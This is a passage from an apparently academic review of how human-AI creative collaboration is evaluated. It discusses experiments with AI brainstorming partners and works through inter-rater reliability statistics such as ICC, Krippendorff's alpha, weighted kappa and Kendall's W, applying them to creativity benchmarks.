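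Users know things that outside raters can't see in a text, such as how much control they had and whether the story is the one they wanted to write. Singh, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity*, reviewed 62 papers on artistic systems and found that systems offering more control left users more satisfied and trusting, with a stronger sense of ownership. Working with a partner can also change how people see themselves. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes an experiment in which people who worked in human pairs felt more creative afterwards, while people who used ChatGPT or a search engine did not.

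The kind of evidence a study has collected isn't always clear. In 34 of the evaluations in Cox and colleagues' review, the people who made the product also rated its quality, and in 48, other people rated it. Makers who enjoyed the work or tried hard might rate their product too generously, so their ratings may not measure only its quality.

A few researchers record what users do instead of asking them. In *Deepening ideas vs. exploring new ones*, Komura, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had 148 people brainstorm with an AI partner about how to increase a café's sales. People trusted the AI more, and adopted more of its ideas, when it developed existing ideas than when it introduced different ones. Measuring adoption shows which suggestions people will accept, but the suggestions they accept easily may be obvious ones.

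For *AI Drawing Partner*, Davis and Rafner (2025) built a drawing program that logs how the user and the AI respond to each other. In ten sessions with one artist, the logs showed different patterns for abstract and representational drawings. Such logs avoid the biases of questionnaires, but someone still has to decide which patterns are good.

### What the model adds

To work out how much a model contributes, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Two differences are useful:

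value added to the person = score of person with model − score of person alone

gain from teamwork = score of person with model − score of whichever does better alone

Suppose people score 2.7 alone and 3.1 with a model, while the model scores 3.3 alone. The model adds 0.4 points to the person's score, but the team scores 0.2 points lower than the model alone. An experiment needs all three conditions to show both differences, and most experiments leave out at least one.

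*Partnering with Generative AI* includes a control group that worked without a model. The study's 486 participants looked for new uses for parts of a car, such as the cameras or speakers. In the "model-led" mode, the participant wrote an idea of up to ten words and GPT-4.1 rewrote it. In the question mode, the model offered analogies and questions, and the participant did the writing. In the suggestion mode, it offered alternatives and improvements. A fourth group used an ordinary chatbot.

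Four experts from a car maker's innovation department rated every idea for originality and usefulness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score. The intraclass correlation for the average of all four experts was .60, so a single expert's ratings would have been less reliable. A program measured diversity by calculating how far each idea was in meaning from the group's other ideas. Participants rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 7 and their mental workload from 0 to 100.

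| Mode | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-led | 3.11 | .309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Question | 2.96 | .379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestion | 2.78 | .333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | .378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No model | 2.68 | .343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Model-led rewriting produced the best ideas, averaging 0.55 standard deviations above the control group (d = 0.55). The question mode had a smaller advantage in quality (d = 0.36), but it scored higher than rewriting on diversity (d = 0.76) and ownership (d = 0.57). It also took much more mental effort.

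The best mode therefore depends on what goes into the index. An index of quality alone puts rewriting first, the question mode second and no model third. Now suppose that quality, diversity and ownership count equally, and express each group's difference from the control group in standard deviations. Calculating from the table and the spread within each pair of groups, which gives slightly different figures for quality from the published ones, we get:

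- Question mode: (0.34 + 0.38 − 0.38) ÷ 3 = 0.11
- No model: 0
- Model-led rewriting: (0.54 − 0.39 − 0.95) ÷ 3 = −0.27

Rewriting drops from first to last of the three. Someone who cared only about ownership would take the model away altogether.

The control group shows what each mode adds to a person working alone. But the study didn't test GPT-4.1 without a human partner, so we can't tell whether the people improved on what it would have written. This matters most for model-led rewriting, where the experts were mostly rating the model's work. The researchers read a random sample of 20 conversations from each mode, and 90% of participants in the model-led sample accepted the rewrite without developing it further.

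The gains came from combining GPT-4.1 with a particular set of prompts and steps. The ordinary chatbot ran on the same model and left quality almost unchanged, at 2.70 against 2.68.

The ten-word limit applied only to the model-led mode, which may have made those participants feel less like authors. A second experiment removed this difference by limiting everyone's first idea to 15 words. In it, 640 people invented products for university students, and 320 students rated 20 ideas each. The quality gains were almost the same for one-step rewriting (d = 0.50) and the question mode (d = 0.49).

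The researchers also added a model-led mode with several rounds of suggestions. The question mode did not produce significantly more diverse results than this mode (d = 0.14), so the lack of diversity in the car experiment may have come more from rewriting everything in one step than from letting the model lead. The difference in ownership was very large, at 1.33 in favor of the question mode.

The student raters also said how likely they would be to buy each product. Ideas from the question mode averaged 2.51, ideas from people with no model 2.34, and ideas from one-step rewriting 2.24. The paper's discussion says that the higher quality of one-step rewriting carried over to purchase intentions, but its ideas had the lowest average. The raters seem to have thought the rewritten products were better without being more willing to buy them.

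### People and models as partners

Luan and colleagues compared pairs of GPT-4 agents with pairs of people, but no person worked with a model. Their experiment therefore does not directly measure how useful a model is to a human partner, though people may cite it as if it did. It might show whether a second agent helps the first, but the paired agents revised their answers over about four exchanges on average, while the single GPT-4 got one attempt. The pairs may have done better only because they revised. A single agent that revised its own draft four times would have been a fairer comparison.

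The differences were large. With four groups, we can use the published F statistics to calculate the share of the variance in ratings that depends on who produced the answer:

share = 3F ÷ (3F + residual degrees of freedom)

For creativity in the first task, F was 53.76 with 398 residual degrees of freedom, so the share is 161.3 ÷ 559.3 = 29%. It was 20% and 39% in the other two tasks. For usefulness, the shares were 4%, 2% and 17%, so an index that gave usefulness more weight would make the groups look more alike.

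Three trained evaluators rated the answers independently, then met to settle extreme disagreements. The researchers tested the evaluators' reliability but gave no coefficient in the main text. Luan and colleagues suggest that the human pairs did worst partly because they were polite and put in less effort. They had no group of people working alone, so they couldn't check whether having a partner held people back.

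Replacing a person's human partner with a model is a more direct test. In *Creative or Uncreative Partner* (2026), Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues randomly assigned people to work with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 pairs). The pairs listed unusual uses for objects and wrote short stories, taking turns to go first.

The teams with GPT-4o at first looked more original than the human pairs. In an interview with McAuliffe (2026) in *Q&A*, Beaty said that the GPT-4o teams produced about 12 uses per object, compared with 10 for the human pairs, and that GPT-4o's ideas were about 13 words long, compared with three for people's. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, and they call it "illusory". This is reasonable if extra words only inflate an originality score, but some of those words may have explained how an idea would work, which a user might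 value.

The key result was that the human pairs' ideas varied more in meaning than those of the human-AI pairs, and the gap grew as they kept working. Part of this gap is expected, since the 68 human pairs contained 136 people, while the 72 people in the other pairs all worked with the same model. However, people's own ideas were also more varied when their partner was human, which is harder to explain by the number of people. Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged when working with the AI.

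This experiment shows what people might lose by replacing a human partner with GPT-4o. It had no participants working alone, so it can't show whether GPT-4o was better than no partner.

Hemmatian and colleagues came closer to separating these effects. Each student had three four-minute sessions, one with a human partner, one with GPT-4, and one with only a fixed list of 16 ideas to read. To keep GPT-4 from having an advantage by producing more ideas, the researchers told it to give one idea per turn in a single sentence. The students then picked their best ideas, and crowdworkers rated these for originality from 1 to 5, with a median of six ratings per idea. The analysis allowed for some raters being stricter than others.

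Ideas from the GPT-4 sessions scored 0.11 points lower than ideas from the human sessions, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.16. The researchers call the two partners statistically equivalent because their test ruled out differences larger than about a third of a point. GPT-4 had to be brief in these sessions, so the result might not hold if it could write at length.

The reading list makes it possible to separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of seeing someone else's ideas. But it isn't a neutral baseline, because some students got highly creative ideas, some got dull ones and some got GPT-4's. Students who began with the highly creative list had more original ideas in later sessions than those who began with GPT-4's list, whichever partner they had.

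The value of a partner also varied with students' "drive", a questionnaire measure of how persistently someone pursues goals. Low-drive students did 0.35 points worse with a human partner than with the reading list, while high-drive students did 0.25 points better with GPT-4 than with the list. These results were exploratory and came from a small sample. If they replicate, a model's usefulness score could depend on which students take part in the study.

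## How inter-rater reliability is calculated

Raters rarely agree completely, and researchers usually express how closely they agree as a single coefficient, such as the .60 for the four experts in the car experiment. There are several formulas for this coefficient, and they can give very different results for the same ratings. Suppose three raters score four outputs from 1 to 5:

| Output | Ann | Ben | Cara | Mean |
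|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Ben always scores an output one point higher than Ann does, and Cara always scores it one point higher than Ben does. The three raters therefore put the outputs in the same order, with the same gaps between them, but never give an output the same score. Whether they agree depends on whether the order and gaps matter more than the exact scores.

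### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a ratio of variances. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give its general form:

ICC = variance of interest ÷ (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

Creativity ratings vary partly because the outputs really differ, and this is the variance that raters are meant to capture. The unwanted variance comes partly from differences in severity, meaning that some raters give lower scores than others across the board. The rest is noise, such as a careless click or one rater's particular dislike of one story.

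Researchers estimate these variances from "mean squares". With n outputs and k raters, the mean squares for the table are:

- **Outputs:** k × the sum of squared distances between the output means and the overall mean, ÷ (n − 1). This is 3 × (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2.
- **Raters:** n × the sum of squared distances between the rater means and the overall mean, ÷ (k − 1). This is 4 × (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.
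- **Error:** 0, because the output's mean and the rater's severity together predict every score exactly.

The consistency ICC ignores severity:

consistency = (outputs − error) ÷ (outputs + (k − 1) × error) = (2 − 0) ÷ (2 + 2 × 0) = 1.00

The absolute-agreement ICC counts severity as unwanted variance:

agreement = (outputs − error) ÷ (outputs + (k − 1) × error + (k ÷ n) × (raters − error)) = 2 ÷ (2 + 0 + ¾ × 4) = .40

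Consistency is enough for a ranking if every rater scores every output, because a harsh rater then lowers all the averages equally. Agreement matters when different raters score different outputs. If only Cara had scored output 1 and only Ann had scored output 3, both outputs would have received a 3, although all three raters think output 3 is two points better.

When each output has its own set of raters, researchers can't separate severity from noise. They use a "one-way" ICC, which replaces the error term with the variance among all the scores for the same output. For the table, that variance is 1, and the one-way ICC is (2 − 1) ÷ (2 + 2 × 1) = .25. Liljequist and colleagues consider this formula misleading if the same raters scored everything and differed in severity, as they did here. They advise calculating all three ICCs. If the three are nearly equal, severity probably isn't a problem.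 If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, researchers should report both.

Papers often identify the ICC formula only by a code. ICC(1,1) is the one-way form, ICC(2,1) measures agreement and ICC(3,1) measures consistency, all for a single rater. Another notation uses ICC(A,1) for agreement and ICC(C,1) for consistency. If the second position contains a k or a number above 1, the coefficient is the reliability of the average of that many raters' scores.

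In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) list ten forms of the coefficient. There are so many partly because researchers can treat their raters either as a sample of possible raters or as the only raters of interest. In Koo and Li's list, this choice changes which raters the result applies to but not the coefficient's value. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat their raters as the only ones of interest. This seems right for most creativity studies, since few readers are interested only in the particular raters a study used.

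### One rater or the average of several

An average of several raters is more reliable than one rater, because their individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability of a single rater, r:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = .25 and 12 raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 12 × .25 ÷ (1 + 11 × .25) = 3 ÷ 3.75 = .80. A single-rater reliability of .25 means three units of unwanted variance for every unit of real variance. Averaging the scores of 12 raters divides the unwanted variance by 12, so the reliability of the average is 1 ÷ (1 + 3/12) = .80.

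*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) reports almost exactly this combination. Fourteen models turned unfinished shapes into drawings, and 12 crowdworkers rated the creativity of each drawing. Agreement between individual raters was .25 by Krippendorff's alpha (explained below), while the consistency ICC for the average of all 12 was .80.

Both figures are correct, but they suggest very different levels of agreement. If two raters' scores correlate at .25 and follow a bell curve, the raters will put a random pair of drawings in the same order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Two panels whose average scores correlate at .80 will agree on the order about 80% of the time. The higher figure applies to Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender's results, which all use the averages, but it is not evidence that people mostly agree about which drawings are creative.

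The formula also helps researchers decide how many raters to hire. To reach a reliability of .75, they need at least 3 × (1 − r) ÷ r raters, rounded up. That is 7 raters if r = .30, 12 if r = .20 and 27 if r = .10. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender ran a pilot with 30 drawings, which gave r = .33 for creativity. They planned for the lower end of the confidence interval, .21, so they chose 12 raters. Planning for the lower value was sensible, because r = .33 would have predicted a reliability of .85 with 12 raters, and the final figure was lower.

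With enough raters, the average rating can have a high ICC despite almost any level of disagreement between individual raters. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The ICC was .31 for a single rater and .99 for the average. The .31 measures agreement and the .99 measures consistency, but this explains little of the gap, because the published mean squares give a consistency ICC of only .39 for a single rater.

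A reader who knows the number of raters can reverse the formula to recover the single-rater figure from the averaged one, R:

r = R ÷ (k − (k − 1) × R)

In the car experiment, the reliability of .60 for the average of four experts corresponds to about .27 for one expert. *CLIN* reports ICCs only for the average of its five raters of Persian texts. These range from .395 for originality to .557 for elaboration, or about .12 to .20 for one rater. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, the ICCs for a panel of three LLM judges range from .48 to .67, or about .24 to .40 for one judge.

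The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If every rater overrates long answers, adding raters won't remove the bias. The ICC will also count the effect of length as a real difference between outputs, so the reliability estimate will be too high.

### Krippendorff's alpha, weighted kappa and Kendall's W

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the ratings with the disagreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

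alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

For numerical scores, a common measure of disagreement is the squared difference between two scores. On each output in the table, the three pairs of raters differ by 1, 1 and 2 points, so the observed disagreement is (1 + 1 + 4) ÷ 3 = 2. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two of the 12 scores, whichever outputs they belong to, which is 2.545. Alpha is 1 − (2 ÷ 2.545) = .21. Alpha is low because, like the agreement ICC, it counts differences in severity as disagreement.

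Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it is convenient for crowdsourced studies. Researchers can also change how it measures disagreement to suit the scale. For unordered categories, any two different answers count as the same amount of disagreement. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender used a version for ordered ratings.

Cohen's kappa also corrects for chance, but it compares only two raters. *Inter-Rater Reliability of the Structured Interview of DSM-IV Personality (SIDP-IV)* gives the formula:

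kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Ann and Ben never give the same score, so their observed agreement is 0. Given how often each of them uses each score, they would match by chance 25% of the time, so kappa is (0 − .25) ÷ (1 − .25) = −.33. This understates how closely they agree, since their scores are always exactly one point apart. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, a two-point gap counts twice as much as a one-point gap, and Ann and Ben's kappa rises to .11. With quadratic weights, a two-point gap counts four times as much, and their kappa is .50. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the weights.

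With more than two raters, researchers can calculate kappa for every pair and average the results, as in *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment*. For the three raters in the table, the average linearly weighted kappa is .07.

Kendall's W uses only the order of the scores. The researcher converts each rater's scores to ranks and adds up the ranks for each output. W is the variance of these totals divided by the largest variance they could have. Ann, Ben and Cara all rank the outputs 1, 2.5, 4 and 2.5, with outputs 2 and 4 tied, so W is 1.00. It would still be 1.00 if Ann had given output 3 a 5, because her order would be the same. The consistency ICC would fall, because the gap between output 3 and the other outputs would be larger in Ann's scores than in Ben's and Cara's.

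W can make agreement look stronger than it is when there are few raters. If three raters' rankings are unrelated, W averages about .33 rather than 0. A W of .50 with three raters corresponds to an average rank correlation of .25 between pairs of raters.

For the 12 scores in the table, the choice of coefficient can therefore move the result almost from one end of the scale to the other:

| Coefficient | What it measures | Value |
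|---|---|---|
| Consistency ICC, one rater | Whether raters see the same gaps between outputs | 1.00 |
| Kendall's W | Whether raters put outputs in the same order | 1.00 |
| Agreement ICC, mean of three raters | How closely another panel of three would match the average scores | .67 |
| Agreement ICC, one rater | How closely another rater would match one rater's scores | .40 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How much closer scores for the same output are than scores picked at random | .21 |
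| Weighted kappa, linear, average of pairs | How much better than chance two raters are at choosing the same or nearby scores | .07 |

The table is an extreme case because it contains no noise, but the problem also affects real data. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that the reliability of a single dataset can be labeled anywhere from "poor" to "almost perfect" depending on the coefficient, so researchers could search for the one that gives the best label. They recommend choosing the coefficient based on how the later analysis will use the ratings.

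### What counts as good agreement

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word such as "fair" or "good", but there are several sets of labels. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* uses the bands from Cicchetti (1994), in which an ICC below .40 is poor, .40 to .59 is fair, .60 to .74 is good, and anything higher is excellent. Koo and Li use stricter bands, in which an ICC below .50 is poor, .50 to .75 is moderate, .75 to .90 is good, and anything higher is excellent.

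For kappa, many researchers use the bands from Landis and Koch (1977). *Feasibility, Interrater Reliability and Internal Consistency of the German Environmental Audit Tool*, for example, follows them in calling values from .60 to .80 "substantial". For alpha, *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool* treats anything below .67 as poor. A coefficient of .65 could therefore be called good, moderate, substantial or poor, depending on the statistic and the bands used.

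Researchers sometimes mix up the labels for ICC values. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* reports a single-rater ICC of .751 and calls it "good", citing Koo and Li. But the bands it lists are Cicchetti's, which would make .751 "excellent".

A label also doesn't show whether the coefficient describes one rater or the average of several. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers scored medical guidelines. Their agreement was "substantial" for a single reviewer (.73) and "almost perfect" for the average of all four (.91). The coefficients for the panel of three LLM judges fall in the "fair" and "good" bands, but those for a single judge would mostly be "poor".

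Koo and Li admit that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. A low ICC can result from disagreement between raters or from outputs that differ little in quality, for instance when most scores are near the top of the scale. The reliability a study needs depends on its purpose. A high coefficient for individual outputs doesn't guarantee that the differences between systems are reliable.

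Koo and Li also recommend applying the labels to the confidence interval instead of the estimate. In their example, the ICC is .932 and its 95% confidence interval runs from .879 to .965, so they call the reliability "good to excellent" rather than "excellent".

To interpret a coefficient, a reader needs to know:

- which coefficient it is, including the form of the ICC, the weights for kappa or the measure of disagreement for alpha
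- whether it describes one rater or an average, and of how many raters
- how many outputs they rated, and whether every rater saw all of them
- the confidence interval
- whether the researchers adjusted the scores first

Papers often don't specify which version of the ICC they used. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients, found that none of the studies that correctly used an ICC specified the version. *CLIN* reports using ICC(2,5), but describes it as measuring "consistency" when it measures absolute agreement.

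*Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* is a better example to follow. Three evaluators scored 132 chatbot answers to dental patients' questions. The paper gives its formulas and covers both the single-rater and averaged forms. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling the answers 5,000 times, keeping each answer's three scores together.

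### Standardizing each rater's scores

Researchers can remove differences in severity before they average the ratings. The usual method is to convert each score to a z-score:

z = (score − the rater's mean) ÷ the rater's standard deviation

Ann, Ben and Cara have different means but the same standard deviation, .82. Their z-scores for the four outputs are identical: −1.22, 0, 1.22 and 0. Standardizing raises absolute agreement from .40 to 1.00, although the raters' judgments haven't changed. An agreement coefficient calculated after standardizing therefore can't show how much the raters originally differed in severity.

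Dividing by the standard deviation also corrects for raters who use more or less of the scale. This is impossible for a rater who gives every output the same score, because their standard deviation is zero. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender excluded three such raters before standardizing the rest.

Standardizing is safe when all raters score the same outputs, but it can remove real differences when they don't. Suppose Dev and Eve are equally severe. Dev rates three weak stories 1, 2 and 3, and Eve rates three strong stories 3, 4 and 5. Both sets of ratings become z-scores of −1, 0 and 1. The best weak story now scores 1 and the worst strong story scores −1, although both originally got a 3. If Dev's stories all came from one model and Eve's all came from another, the two models would now have the same average.

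Dividing by the standard deviation causes a similar problem, because a slight preference among similar stories can count for more than a strong preference among varied ones. If a rater gives four nearly identical stories 3, 3, 3 and 4, the last one gets a z-score of 1.5. The best of four very different stories rated 1, 2, 4 and 5 gets only 1.1.

In *PainterBench*, each rater saw only one batch of 30 drawings. After standardizing and rescaling to a range from 0 to 1, the models' average creativity scores ran from .35 to .81. The batches therefore can't have been sorted by model, because standardizing would have removed the differences between models. The average quality of a random batch of 30 will typically differ from the overall average by 1 ÷ √30, or about .18 standard deviations, and standardizing removes that difference too. The resulting error matters little for a model's average over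 150 drawings spread across many batches, but more for comparing two individual drawings from different batches.

If researchers can't have every rater score every output, they can have all raters score a few of the same ones and use those scores to estimate how strict each rater is. A statistical model that accounts for differences in strictness, like the one Hemmatian and colleagues used, can distinguish a strict rater from a weak batch of outputs only if raters scored some of the same outputs or were assigned outputs at random.

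## How far people agree about creativity

People who rate the same work for creativity agree closely in some studies and hardly at all in others. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies in which trained raters scored about 49,000 German answers to the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), and agreement was high in all eight. In *CLIN*, five raters of short Persian literary texts agreed far less. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas) compared experts with ordinary readers of five-sentence stories. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender had crowdworkers rate drawings, most of them by AI models.

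The table compares these results with those for Baer and colleagues' children's stories and for the car-part ideas in *Partnering with Generative AI*. Where researchers published the reliability of the raters' average score, the last column gives the reliability this implies for a single rater, calculated by reversing the Spearman-Brown formula.

| What people rated | Raters | Coefficient | Value | One rater |
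|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories (Baer and colleagues) | 13 writers, editors, teachers and psychologists | Average correlation between pairs | .76 | .76 |
| German AUT answers (Saretzki and colleagues) | Two or more trained raters per study | Consistency ICC, average of three | .79 to .90 | .55 to .75 |
| Ideas for car parts (*Partnering with Generative AI*) | Four company experts | ICC, average of four | .60 | .27 |
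| Drawings (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender) | 12 crowdworkers per drawing | Krippendorff's alpha | .25 | .25 |
| Persian texts, overall creativity (*CLIN*) | Five graduate students | Agreement ICC, average of five | .49 (.40 to .56 across six dimensions) | .16 (.12 to .20) |
| Five-sentence stories (Ismayilzada and colleagues) | Two psychology graduate students | ICC, type not stated | .62 to .90 | Unclear |
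| The same task | Five crowdworkers per story | ICC, type not stated | .43 to .71 | Unclear |

One trained rater of German answers is three to five times as reliable as one rater of Persian texts. Part of the gap comes from the formulas, because only the Persian coefficient counts differences in how harshly raters score as disagreement. If the ICCs for the five-sentence stories are for ratings averaged across raters, a single expert had a reliability of .45 to .82 and a single crowdworker .13 to .33.

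### Why short answers can be easy to agree on

Many AUT answers are obviously uncreative, and raters' agreement on those can produce a high correlation even if they don't agree about which of the creative answers are best. Suppose half the answers are obvious uses, such as building a wall with a brick, and two raters give each of them a 1. If the raters independently score the other half at random, giving each answer a 3, 4 or 5, their scores for the full set will still correlate at about .87.

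Real raters do better than that, but the German data had some of the same features. Most ratings fell in the lower and middle part of the scale. Saretzki and colleagues suggest that instructions to produce as many uses as possible lead to many uncreative answers, on which raters typically agree very well. A set of answers from strong language models might contain no obvious ones, and because of this restriction of range, a high coefficient from a study of people may not carry over to it.

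Training also helps raters agree. In each of the eight studies, the researchers taught their raters what to look for, generally an answer that was both novel and effective, and gave them a written guide. AUT answers are also easier to agree on because they usually contain one idea, whereas two readers who agree about a story's plot, style and ending can still weigh them differently.

But short texts and trained raters don't guarantee agreement. The Persian texts were often a single sentence, and their raters met beforehand to agree on how to apply the criteria and used a three-point scale with a description of every point. Their agreement was still the lowest in the table, while Baer's judges agreed well about whole stories without any training.

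The Persian raters may have worked too fast. Each of them scored 200 texts on six dimensions in about two hours, which leaves about six seconds per score, including reading time. The texts were also all attempts at literary writing on five themes, such as love and despair, so there were probably few that everyone would call uncreative.

Agreement about the drawings depends partly on what raters know about the work. Raters of an earlier collection of human drawings answered the same question on the same five-point scale, and their alpha was .40, compared with .25 in Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender's study. The earlier raters saw each drawing's title, which Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender left out. The instructions were to judge the idea and not the skill, which is hard if you can't tell what the drawing is meant to be. Practice could also explain some of the difference. The earlier study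 had 50 raters for 11,075 drawings, with a median of eight ratings per drawing, so each rater must have scored roughly 1,800 drawings on average, while the later crowdworkers scored 30 each.

### The Human Creativity Benchmark

Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* that disagreement among judges is often the most useful part of the data. They asked 28 professionals from 13 countries to judge AI-made designs in five domains: website landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The professionals came from Contra, a network of freelancers, and all the researchers list Contra as an affiliation.

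Only the landing pages and apps came from language models, which wrote them as code. The other three domains used image or video models, so the results provide little evidence about creative writing. In each domain, four models answered the same prompts in three phases. They proposed a design direction in the ideation phase, developed it in the mockup phase, and made specific edits in the refinement phase.

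For each prompt, raters compared the four outputs in pairs and chose a favorite from each of the six pairs. They also explained their choices in writing and rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was, and how visually appealing it was. Raters did not see the models' names, and the order was random. Despite the benchmark's name, none of the three scales covered creativity or originality.

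The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha separately for each model in each domain and phase, which gave 60 values. The lowest is −.13, for Flux 2 Pro's mockups of ad images, and the highest is .77, for Flux 2 Max's mockups of brand images. The median is .14, and 12 values are below zero, which means that raters agreed less than they would by chance.

These figures are easy to misread, because an alpha within one model's outputs leaves out all agreement about which model is better. Suppose two raters score two landing pages by each of two models:

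| Output | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, page 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Model A, page 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Model B, page 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B, page 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both raters clearly prefer model A. Alpha is .83 across all four pages, but −.50 within each of models A and B.

The real landing pages had a similar pattern in the ideation phase. The four alphas were between −.06 and .08, yet raters agreed fairly well on how to order the models, and Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its comparisons. A low alpha may therefore mean that a model's outputs are about equally good. For brand images in the same phase, GPT Image 1.5 had the highest average ratings but an alpha of only .05. Gemini 3's image model had lower ratings and an alpha of .59. Raters made it their top choice more often than GPT Image 1.5 (38% against 33% of the time), but it won a smaller share of its head-to-head comparisons (49% against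 63%). These numbers would fit a model that makes some excellent images and some poor ones, with raters agreeing on which are which.

Each alpha is also based on very little data. The released dataset has 95 prompts for 15 combinations of domain and phase, so a typical alpha covers about six outputs. Each output has between five and six raters on average (2,116 sets of ratings for 380 outputs). With so few outputs, one odd image can change alpha a lot, and the researchers give no confidence intervals.

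Kendall's W is more informative here because it measures whether raters put the models in the same order. It rose with each phase for ad images but fell after the first phase for landing pages. The table also gives the gap between the best and worst models' average ratings, calculated from the published averages for the three scales.

| | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad images, Kendall's W | .345 | .436 | .549 |
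| Ad images, gap between models | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Landing pages, Kendall's W | .484 | .293 | .333 |
| Landing pages, gap between models | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With five raters, a W of .549 corresponds to an average rank correlation of .44 between two raters, and a W of .293 to only .12. Unrelated rankings would give a W of about .20.

Hopkins and colleagues attribute the two patterns to what raters were looking at. Comments about typography in ad images rose from 3% in the ideation phase to about 34% in the refinement phase. It's easier to agree that text is unreadable than that an image has the right mood. By the last phase, all the landing pages worked, so raters chose the ones they personally liked.

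A simpler explanation for the lower agreement is that the models may have become more alike while raters' standards stayed the same. W was above .40 in the three cases where the models' averages were far apart, and below .35 in the three where they were close. But averages also move closer together when raters disagree about which model is best, so this pattern doesn't establish that the models became more alike.

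The researchers also argue that a single ranking hides how models change between phases. They report that no model led all three phases in any domain. This is true when models are ranked by the share of comparisons they won, but Gemini 3's image model led all three phases for brand images when ranked by the share of first places.

### Taste or error

According to the paper's abstract, disagreement between professionals "reflects genuine differences in taste, not measurement error". The introduction says only that it isn't always noise. If raters disagree because of error, averaging more ratings gets closer to the right answer. But if they disagree because of taste, there may be no right answer, and the average depends on whose tastes the panel includes. For example, two designs can both average 3, one because everybody finds it passable and the other because half the raters give it a 5 and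 half a 1. A client looking for something distinctive might want only the second.

Hopkins and colleagues rely mainly on the written comments. One rater called an ad image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. A rater of desktop apps admitted to judging by personal taste. Such comments show that people had reasons for their choices, but not that they would choose the same way next week, and people can find reasons for a careless choice after making it.

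The researchers also say that raters agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about its visual appeal, as one would expect if differences in taste caused the disagreement. But their tables report alpha by model and phase, not by scale, so readers can't see how large the difference was.

The best way to separate taste from error is to have the same person rate the same outputs twice. Suppose that the differences between scores have three sources: quality that all raters recognize (Q), the rater's stable taste (T), and error that changes from one occasion to the next (E). If these are unrelated, then:

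correlation between two raters = Q ÷ (Q + T + E)

correlation between one rater's two sets of scores = (Q + T) ÷ (Q + T + E)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the share of variance that comes from taste. Whatever the second correlation lacks to reach 1 is error. A correlation of .25 between raters, about what the drawings had, could mean either of these:

| Same rater, two occasions | Shared quality | Taste | Error |
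|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| .35 | 25% | 10% | 65% |

The claim about taste would be mostly right in the first case, but in the second, raters would hardly agree with their own earlier ratings if they rated the same work again. Hopkins and colleagues report no repeat ratings, so we don't know which case their professionals resemble.

In a repeat test, raters who remember their first scores will look more consistent than they are, so the second session should come some weeks later. A stable misunderstanding can also look like taste. Saretzki and colleagues describe a rater who doesn't know that a guiro is a musical instrument and so might mark an answer as incomprehensible. The rater would do this every time, but a dictionary could correct the mistake.

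The benchmark's pairwise choices allow a quicker check. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A, has no consistent order of preference. Four outputs make six pairs and so 64 possible sets of choices, of which only 24 form a consistent ranking. A rater who clicked at random would therefore be consistent on 37.5% of prompts, on average. If the professionals were consistent on nearly all prompts, careless clicking could not be the main cause of disagreement, although their preferences might still change from day to day.

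The crowdworkers who rated drawings agreed less about how creative they were (alpha = .25) than about how recognizable they were (alpha = .40). The same people scored the same drawings in the same sitting, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the difference. They may have had different ideas of creativity, or the drawings may have differed less in creativity than in recognizability.

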